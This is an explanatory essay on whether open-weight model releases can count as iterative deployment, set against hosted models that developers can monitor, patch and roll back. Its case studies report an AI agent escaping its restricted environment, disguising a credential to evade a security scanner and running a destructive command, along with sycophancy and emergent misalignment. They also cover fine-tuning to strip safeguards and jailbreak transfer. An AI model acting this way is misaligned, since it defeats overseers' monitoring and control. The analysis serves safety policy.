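# Can open-weight AI releases count as iterative deployment when they cannot be undone?

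## What iterative deployment promises and what releasing weights means

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps and using the lessons from each step to correct the systems and decide on the next step. OpenAI treats it as a safety principle and practises it mostly on models that run on computers it controls. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta instead published a series of language models called Llama as downloadable files. Once people had downloaded the files, Meta could not recall or fix their copies. Whether such a series counts as iterative deployment depends on what the term requires and on how models reach their users.

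### Weights, hosting and downloads

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. The weights are fixed when training ends. They contain most of what the developer paid for, and a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

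The weights are an ordinary but large computer file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running the model takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, around $200,000 worth of chips. Smaller models can run on a laptop.

Most people never handle weights. They use a hosted model, which runs on servers its developer controls, through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it requests. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can log requests, limit how many a customer sends, block accounts or put a filter in front of the model. Solaiman and colleagues note that the model behind an API can also change without notice. They count that as a risk for people who build on it, but being able to change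 the model also lets the developer repair it quickly.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own hardware, or pay a company to run it for them on servers the developer does not own. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence conditions and without the training code, so most specialists do not call them open source. The licence matters less for correction than it might seem, because forbidding a use does not stop people from running the model that way on their own computers.

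Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, and it costs far less than training one from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write up medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one to handle a language the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

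A developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so it is not the work of opponents of open release.

### OpenAI's doctrine

OpenAI developed its case for iterative deployment over several years. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) already contained the central observation that deploying models had taught the company far more about misuse than research alone could have. People misused the models, but often not in the ways the company had feared most.

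OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave the fuller statement in February 2023. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company proposed to approach AGI through a succession of weaker systems, gaining experience with each, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that testing before release is not enough, because no laboratory can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

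By early March 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered it, OpenAI had turned this into a view about how AI arrives. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures. In the first, AGI comes as a sudden jump from solving toy problems to changing the world, and the best anyone can do is practice for it by treating today's weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI said it had once held this view and had initially withheld GPT-2 because of it. In the second, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and deployment helps safety because developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

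Optimists rely on iterative deployment because it could allow more than one attempt at alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. If there is only one attempt, a system powerful enough to do irreparable harm has to be right when it is first switched on, and engineers rarely get anything complicated right the first time. But if each new system is only somewhat stronger than the last, mistakes should show up while they are still small, and people can fix them before the stakes rise, as they do in ordinary engineering.

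The argument depends on lessons from one system carrying over to the next. OpenAI called insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expressed stronger doubts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supported iterative deployment for current systems but expected abrupt changes between models, after which old precautions might stop working. He thought the practice worthwhile only if developers also use it to find out when to stop. Fortune reported a different complaint from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who said the 2025 statement inclined the company towards releasing models unless someone could produce incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

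The argument also depends on being able to fix mistakes once someone has found them. A company that hosts its models gets this ability almost automatically, which may be why OpenAI said so little about it in its early statements.

### The correction loop

To correct a deployed model, someone has to notice a fault, find its cause, make a fix, and get it into the copies people are using.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that parents ask about doses of children's medicine. After an update, the chatbot starts to read pounds as kilograms and gives doses that are more than double what they should be. A pharmacist complains. Staff search the stored conversations and find several hundred with the same error, all since the update. Engineers replay them on the old version of the model, which gets them right, and on the new one, which fails whenever a parent writes "lb". They trace the error to a batch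 of training examples in which every weight was in kilograms.

The company can now restore the old version within minutes (a rollback), which stops the harm while its engineers work on a fix. They then fine-tune the new version on better examples, test it against the saved conversations and load the repaired weights onto the servers. The next parent who opens the app gets a correct answer without installing anything or knowing there was a problem. The company can also use its records to warn the parents who got a wrong answer.

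The fourth step looks like a formality in this story, because the company has every copy.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and tended to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent and better documented episode. It involved a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had so far given only to its staff. Staff told the model to post results only on an internal channel. The model instead followed a benchmark's instructions to submit them to a public code repository, and spent about an hour finding a hole in the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet. In another case it split an access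 credential into two disguised fragments so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the earlier ones had. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and resumed limited access.

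According to a footnote, OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and several later record-setting entries built on its method. OpenAI could pause the model because it held the weights, but it could not recall the text others had already read.

### Two readings

OpenAI's statements support two readings of the doctrine, which differ at the fourth step. On the weak reading, a developer deploys iteratively if it releases a series of systems and learns from each how to improve the next. It does not have to do anything to the copies already in use. On the strong reading, the developer must also be able to correct those copies by repairing, restricting or withdrawing the model.

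When OpenAI explained the term directly, it mostly used it in the weak sense. In its 2025 statement, the method is to "learn from the current system" for the benefit of the next one. The statement's passage on iterative deployment describes feedback that guides research on the next generation of safety measures. In the same passage, OpenAI did not rule out sharing weights, but asked developers to consider first how a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had named open-sourcing, alongside the company's API, as a way to spread the use of AI. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019.

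Language that supports the strong reading often appears only a few paragraphs away. In April 2023 OpenAI wrote that offering its best models through its own services "allows us to monitor for and take action on misuse". Two months earlier it had called for public standards on when a developer should "pull a model from production use". In its 2025 statement, OpenAI lists "continuous monitoring post-deployment" among its defences and asks that humans remain able to "intervene and deactivate capabilities". It made that last request about AI systems that run on personal devices and outside central servers, which is where downloaded weights end up. By July 2026 OpenAI had explicitly linked iterative deployment to the ability to reverse a release, presenting the episode with the long-running model as a vindication of iterative deployment and concluding that testing before release must go with "the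 ability to pause or roll back when needed".

Other phrases could fit either sense. The 2023 statement recommends "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and such a loop can run within a single release or from one release to the next. *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (TechTalks, 2023) interpreted the loop as requiring the tools to gather feedback constantly and update the models regularly, which is closer to the strong sense.

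So the texts do not settle the matter. Up to 2025, the weak reading fits OpenAI's explanations of the term better, but the strong reading fits what the company did with most of its products. Mowshowitz instead distinguished "open" from "closed" iterative deployment. On this view both count, but a developer can be much bolder with the closed kind because it has better options if something goes wrong.

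How much the choice between readings matters depends on the flaw. If a flawed model does modest harm and its users move to the successor within months, learning for the next release may be all the optimist needs. But if the flaw can do grave damage for as long as copies survive, a better successor does not stop the damage, so that model had to be right the first time. OpenAI also hopes that gradual release gives society time to adapt. This hope does not depend on the strong reading, because people can get used to a downloaded model as well as to a hosted one.

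### Meta's sequence

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, with other versions in between. Its next family, Muse Spark, began as a hosted model, but Meta published the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 (Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta could learn from each release before making the next. But a fix in Llama 4 doesn't reach someone running Llama 3.1 on their own server unless they choose to switch. This leaves open whether later releases can substitute for correcting earlier ones, which the developer cannot do.

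## The case that releasing weights ends correction

In July 2025, about a week before it planned to publish the weights of a language model, OpenAI postponed the launch to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in a post quoted by Gizmodo that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, as saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could never retire the model. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company went ahead with the release on 5 August but kept its most valuable technology private. OpenAI had to learn as much as it could from the tests before then, because it would not be able to withdraw the weights later.

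The strongest form of the argument applies even to a model that is not dangerous when released. It starts from OpenAI's premise that testing cannot find every fault. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) add in *Deployment corrections* that some dangers arise only after testing. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, for example by connecting it to other software or building it into an agent, a program that works through a long task by itself. A model can therefore pass every test and become dangerous a year later without any change to its weights. Only those who control the copies can then restrict it, and publishing the weights permanently gives that control to everyone who downloads them.

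Few people dispute that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back published weights wholesale. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found in 2024 that developers who publish weights can neither withdraw access nor moderate use. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their plan for responding to incidents because the restrictions they propose would be "largely unenforceable" for those models.

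People disagree about how much follows from this. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models off public download and leave weaker ones open.

### The host's levers, one by one

Monitoring comes before the other means of correction, since a company can only act on problems it has seen. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customer data from its hosted model Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. The developer of a downloaded model has no such records. It can count downloads from its own page, read complaints and research papers, and look at the modified versions people choose to post. A hospital running its own copy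 may keep excellent logs, but it does not have to share them, and it may have wanted its own copy for confidentiality.

Rate limits cap how much anyone can ask of a model in a given time. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap after a long quiet period. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes now run without a break, and an opposition group uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. The only cap on a downloaded copy is its owner's hardware, which may be a tight limit but is not one the developer can lower.

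Account bans are impossible, because people can run a downloaded copy without an account. The closest substitute is the licence, which lets the developer sue a company that breaks its terms, provided the developer learns of the breach and can identify the company.

A host can also run filters, separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and users of a hosted model cannot turn them off. A developer can publish a filter along with its weights, and a bank with a customer-service bot will probably install it, but someone who wants the blocked output can run the model without the filter. Refusals trained into the weights come with the download, though fine-tuning can remove them.

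A developer that releases weights keeps most of its ability to patch the model. It can retrain the model as easily as a hosted one and publish the result as a new version, but it cannot replace the old version on other people's machines. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with hosts, who can roll out a fix to every user at once.

Rollback is the only means of correction that downloading partly improves, at least for the user. A bad update cannot reach people who have not installed it, and anyone who dislikes a new version can go back to the old file. But the developer cannot move users back, and if the fault was in the first version, there is no earlier one to return to.

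The remaining option is shutdown, which for O'Brien and colleagues ranges from taking a model off the market to cutting the power or destroying the files. Once people have copies, the developer can still delete its download page and switch off any version it hosts. This stops some new users from getting the model but doesn't affect those who already have it.

The loss is greatest for models whose safety depends on these levers. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing its safeguards. It expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that works across a wide range of requests. The company therefore tries to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and to monitor closely enough to detect and stop the attacks that succeed. If it published the weights of a model protected this way, it would immediately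 lose the ability to detect and stop those attacks. The loss would be much less for a small model that could do little harm even without safeguards.

Hosting a model makes correction possible, but the host may still fail to act. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers build products on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours, before anyone depended on it. Shutting down a model today could break thousands of applications and send their owners to a competitor. Monitoring can also fail if staff have too much data to examine or have learned to ignore false alarms.

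### Three kinds of fault

The damage from losing these levers depends heavily on whether the people running the model want the fault fixed. Some faults are defects that users want fixed, some are abilities that misusers want to keep, and some are harmful tendencies that nobody has noticed yet.

Suppose a clinic uses downloaded weights to run the chatbot that misreads pounds as kilograms and gets children's doses wrong. The developer announces and publishes repaired weights, and the clinic installs them because it does not want to harm its patients. Open-source software has worked this way for decades. Volunteers or companies publish a security fix, and the people who run servers install it because an unrepaired server puts their own data at risk. The system is slow and leaves gaps, but the people who need to install a fix usually have a reason to do so.

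Even this easy case is somewhat harder with models. If the clinic fine-tuned the old version on its own notes, it has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and test the result. It may also have downloaded a version that someone else had modified, and may not know which original it came from. Toh and Jain describe how people repeatedly modify and re-upload models until the connection to the first release is hard to trace, and note that a safety test of the original reveals little about these descendants. Bengio and colleagues add that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws. Repairs to the original do not automatically carry over to the models built on it.

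Now suppose a released model turns out to be good at writing malicious software. The developer trains a version that cannot do this and asks everyone to switch. Most users do, since they only wanted help with ordinary programming. Criminals keep the old version, which they now know can write malicious software because the developer announced it. If a million people have the model and 99% of them switch, 10,000 people still have the old version, including those most likely to cause harm. The share of users who switch is therefore a poor measure of success here, though it is a good one when the clinic's chatbot needs fixing.

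The comparison with open-source software fails here because some users of a model will not want the fix. Someone who runs a server with a security hole has a reason to patch it, as the likely victim of an attack, but someone who runs a model to attack others will not install an update that removes that ability. A host can remove the ability or close the account without the attacker's consent, whereas a voluntary update works only if the attacker chooses to install it.

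Old copies can also help attackers defeat the safeguards on models that developers still control. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which users of a leaked model develop prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger hosted model. The company hosting it cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough and has to take it offline.

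Correction cannot start until somebody sees the problem, so an unnoticed tendency causes trouble at an earlier stage. For example, the long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had a habit of looking for a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up when they ran into the limits of theirs, and OpenAI's tests had not captured the new habit. OpenAI's staff found it because they were the only users and the company was recording what the model did.

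If the same model had been available for download, thousands of people might each have seen one odd episode. Some would have complained online, but nobody would have had the records needed to recognise a pattern. But Bengio and colleagues point out that open weights let many more researchers study a model, which makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw. Researchers can also look inside the network for the cause, which they cannot do through a chat window. Openness may therefore help people notice and diagnose some faults, especially those that show up in deliberate experiments, though it helps less with faults that appear only over hours or days of ordinary use.

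Even after someone discovers the tendency, users have to decide whether they want it fixed. In OpenAI's case, many might not have wanted that, because the persistence that led the model to break out also made it good at hard problems. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Its staff had to accept those interruptions, but a user with a downloaded copy could have switched the safeguards off.

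Voluntary updates therefore help mainly with defects that users want fixed. These may well include most of the faults that ordinary users notice. But such updates do little to prevent deliberate misuse, which is the main worry of people who want to keep the weights of the strongest models private.

### What withdrawals have achieved

In November 2022, before the Llama series began, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific literature, and closed it after three days because the model made things up. O'Brien and colleagues list this as a shutdown, alongside Tay, but Meta closed only the demonstration. The Galactica team said at the time that the models remained available to researchers, so people could still run Galactica themselves.

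When Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, it tried to control who received the weights by offering them only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file directly from others who have it. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried the files or a tool for fetching them, including the code-sharing site GitHub. Websites can comply with such requests, but the torrent had no central server to remove, and it kept working. The leak also shows that a developer can lose control of weights it never decided to publish, once enough outsiders hold a copy.

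Microsoft had a better chance of getting a model back, because it noticed its mistake within hours and knew exactly what was wrong, but it still could not undo the release. Its researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had accidentally missed a required step, toxicity testing, and was completing it quickly. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A chat group devoted to the model carried a link to more copies.

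A year later, OpenAI was slower to correct GPT-4o, but its correction was far more effective. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, and on 28 April it began a rollback that took about a day. Users had three days of bad answers, some potentially dangerous, and OpenAI could not take back what the model had already told them. But after the rollback, nobody could keep using the faulty version through ChatGPT, including people who had enjoyed the flattery.

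OpenAI corrected the long-running model more fully before restoring limited access. In July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, the company reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and its replayed test situations did not exactly reproduce the originals. In one lapse that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI could accept such lapses because it was still monitoring the model and could pause it again.

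Microsoft acted faster than OpenAI but was less able to correct its release, because OpenAI held every copy of GPT-4o, while some copies of WizardLM-2 were outside Microsoft's control. The two cases clearly support the claim about control, but they are weaker evidence of harm. The reports on WizardLM-2 describe copies that survived, but do not describe anyone being hurt as a result. Both models also had limited capabilities by the standards of 2026.

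### Hubs, clouds and chips

Defenders of open release can reply that other companies have some of the control the developer gave up. People usually download weights from a website, run large models on rented computers and depend on chips that a few companies make. The website, the cloud provider or the chipmaker could therefore restrict access to what it supplies.

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their listings. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may not look any further. Removal does little to stop determined misusers, who can find a copy elsewhere or may have saved one already. Some developers avoid the sites altogether. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model by posting a torrent link on Twitter, so 404 Media titled its article *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*.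 Mistral released a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, the same way in December.

Cloud companies can do more, especially with large models. Few people own the hardware to run the largest version of Llama 3.1, so most who want to use it have to rent machines or pay someone to run it for them. NTIA therefore expected legal takedowns to work better for models that are large or heavily used. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could trace a harmful deployment to the customer who rented the machines, then shut the deployment down. They compare this to taking down the servers behind a website that sells illegal drugs.

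A company that offers an open model as a service can log requests to its copy, filter them, ban customers and replace the weights with a repaired version. For people who use a large open model this way, all seven of the host's levers still exist, but they belong to many separate companies, and the developer has to persuade each one to act. A customer banned by one company can move to another.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 just after OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had started offering it. OctoAI kept the model available under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft had built on, and published its own toxicity tests. That may have been reasonable, but OctoAI rather than Microsoft decided whether those customers could keep using the model.

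Cloud companies also have trouble seeing what their customers do. They know how many chips each customer rents, because they bill for them, but not necessarily which model is running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks for new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. This might catch someone training a large model or serving one to many people, but someone running a single copy of Llama 3.1 405B on eight chips would fall far below the threshold.

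The hardware barrier is also lower than it looks. People can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which reduces its quality somewhat. At half a byte per weight instead of one, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to about 200 gigabytes, which fits on three H100 chips. Hardware also gets cheaper. A model that only a data centre can run in its first year may fit on a good workstation a few years later, so any control that relies on the model's size weakens as a released copy ages.

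Governments could make cloud companies and hubs use the powers they have. In the United States in 2026, the debate over Chinese open-weight models included proposals to hold companies liable for hosting them, and the Treasury secretary said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on its export blacklist and was relying on narrower steps such as bans on government purchases.

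Controls on chips are even blunter. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Such a rule can limit how many copies of a powerful model someone abroad can run, but it restricts flawed and repaired models alike, since both use the same chips, and it does not affect chips that people already own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security pointed out that controlling exports of the open models themselves would also do little about misuse at home.

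So the reply is partly right. Other companies can usefully cut off some users of a large model and correct the copies they run. For a model small enough to run on a laptop, almost the only option left is to make the file harder to find.

### Recall by law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act looks designed for this problem. It lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act gives providers of models released before August 2025, which include every Llama model up to Llama 4, until August 2027 to meet their obligations.

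The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not separately for models. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service, or disable it.

Withdrawing an open-weight Llama model would be fairly simple. Meta could delete its download pages, end any hosted service and ask Hugging Face to remove its copies. This would reduce new downloads, which is worthwhile if the Commission acts early. For a recall, Meta could ask everyone who had registered for a download to delete the file. Some large companies would do so, but Meta would have no way to check the others or disable their copies. Since the definition depends on a measure's aim, Meta might comply in full even if nobody deleted a copy.

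European law has more force against businesses that build products on the model. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, whichever model it runs on. Such an order works against a company with an office in Europe and customers who would notice, but not against an anonymous user or someone outside the EU who has no business there. The threat of an order under Article 93 might also make developers more careful before they publish, which may be the most useful thing the article can do about open weights.

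An order can take effect very quickly when the developer still holds the weights. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken. It said the government had pointed to one narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government could halt a model with hundreds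 of millions of users, and later reverse that decision, by writing to one company.

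## The case that a series of open releases is itself iterative deployment

Defenders of open release mostly accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they deny that corrections have to reach the old copies. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist throughout the Llama series, expects AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement", according to a slide quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, he called this a long, arduous process and dismissed as preposterous the idea that someone will switch on a gigantic computer that takes over the world a minute later. OpenAI similarly describes AGI as one point in a series of systems, but LeCun concludes that developers should publish the weights as they go.

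Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the company's case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, the letter he published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models should be safer because anyone can examine them, and that if everyone has similar models, large institutions with more computing power can keep small bad actors in check. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he went further and called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He thinks no single superintelligence, meaning an AI beyond human ability, could be benevolent to everyone, because people want conflicting things.

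Meta also had commercial reasons to say this. Nolan (2026) notes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness set Meta apart from both companies. The arguments could still be right, but some of them depend on Meta being willing to hold a model back.

### Correcting the next model

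A manufacturer can learn from a faulty product without repairing every one it has sold. On this view, a developer can likewise use each model release to fix what was wrong with the last. The comparison with cars and aeroplanes is a little too favourable to open releases, since carmakers also recall cars and regulators ground aircraft. But old models tend to lose their users. Zuckerberg says people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price, so even a two-month lead is valuable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that American developers could use new releases to spread new safeguards around the world quickly.

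Criminals can still keep an old model because it lacks the new safeguards. LeCun argues that rapid, open progress makes "the bad guys always trail behind". Zuckerberg adds that defenders will have more computing power, which lets them get more out of the same models, and will sometimes have better models too. If they are right, a criminal's flawed model becomes less dangerous each year even if no one changes it, because banks and email providers keep improving their defences.

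That is plausible for hacking, where attackers and defenders compete, but it fails for some other harms. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes how people used open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Many such models run on a laptop or a phone. An old one still makes convincing pictures, and a better model elsewhere does not help the person in them. The paper, whose 25 co-authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, describes considerable benefits of open models but concludes that people would go on misusing the ones already released, however good the safeguards on future models.

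Improving the next model also requires knowing what went wrong with the last one. Without a host's usage records, developers of open models must get that feedback elsewhere.

### Outside researchers as a source of feedback

Companies that host their models generally let outsiders see only the output text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that with the weights, researchers can also see the model's internal states and the probability of every possible output. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same public tools a criminal would use.

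Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, show what this access can add. They studied why Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, sometimes produced text resembling a breakdown. They gave nine models questions and puzzles, many of them impossible, and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Another AI model then rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, with 4,000 responses per model. In conversations of eight turns, more than 70% of responses from the 27-billion-weight Gemma model scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for every model outside Gemma and Gemini, Google's hosted family. The problem has practical consequences, since users had already reported Gemini deleting a whole project after a bout of self-criticism.

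Anyone with an account could have discovered this much, and five of the nine models were closed, but the researchers needed the weights to find the cause. They compared Gemma with two other open families, Qwen and OLMo, using both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the finished assistant from each. They gave all six models the same half-written answers to continue. When the opening was calm, 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The fault therefore seems to come from the later training that turns Gemma into an assistant.

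They then trained their own copy of Gemma to prefer calm answers, using 280 frustrated answers, each paired with a calm answer to the same question. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics and reasoning. So three outsiders noticed a fault, traced it to a stage of training and made a fix. But they thought it would be much better for the developer to change its own training, because a later fix might hide a problem without removing its cause.

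A second finding comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on narrow sets of bad advice, for example about medicine. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In a companion paper, members of the team found a pattern of internal activity behind the behaviour. Removing it also suppressed the behaviour in models trained on different bad advice. Other researchers had first seen the effect in GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which gave them no way to look inside the model.

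It is unclear whether any developer changed a model because of either finding. In the fine-tuning study, the researchers caused the fault themselves, so the lesson was as much for people who adapt models as for the original developers. The Gemma result is a better example of feedback a developer could use, since it identifies the stage of training to change. Outsiders can clearly do much of the noticing and diagnosing of faults, but this counts as iterative deployment only if the developer also uses the results.

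### Small harms as warnings

One argument for a series of open releases is that mistakes can show up while the models are still weak and the harm is small. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread gradually, like electricity, and that organisations will trust it with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also think the risks of AI are hard to establish before deployment, so a policy that waits until every risk is known will do badly.

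Zuckerberg applies similar reasoning to biological and chemical weapons. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". This is iterative deployment in the weak sense, but unlike a fault in a chatbot, the first harmful example could kill people.

The warnings are also useful only if someone receives them. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other hostile groups actually use AI. The main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists do not hear about or do not find interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models partly because such models help research on risks, but concede that closed models may be easier to monitor. Better incident reporting would help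 with both kinds of model, but more with open ones, because their developers start with less information.

### Marginal risk

Some releases may need little correction because they add little danger. Kapoor and colleagues define a release's marginal risk as the extra harm from misuse compared with what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg similarly asked whether a model helps people do more harm than a quick web search would.

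Their method has six steps. An assessor describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then works out how serious it would be without open models and what defences would already exist. The last three steps are to look for evidence of what open models add, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They stressed that these studies were insufficient by themselves to show that open models increased the risk, but not necessarily flawed.

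They also judged the marginal risk to be low for finding security holes in software, because attackers already had free automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of criminals using open models successfully for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but a fine-tuned open model made them easy for people with no skill, and good defences were hard to find.

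The finding on security holes describes the models of early 2024. In the same period, LeCun told TIME that current models only repeat what people can get from Google, but he added that "future systems are a different story". By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI might once again upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

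If an assessor compares each model in a series with whatever is already available, the previous release becomes part of the baseline. Ten releases that each make an attack 10% easier would all look minor, though together they would make it about 2.6 times as easy. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline never comes back down. The assessor can avoid understating the combined effect by comparing the newest model with the situation before the series began, which the method allows because it leaves the choice of baseline open. Kapoor and colleagues also say that the method does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, which are much of the reason for wanting to be able to correct a model.

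### The power to change everyone's model

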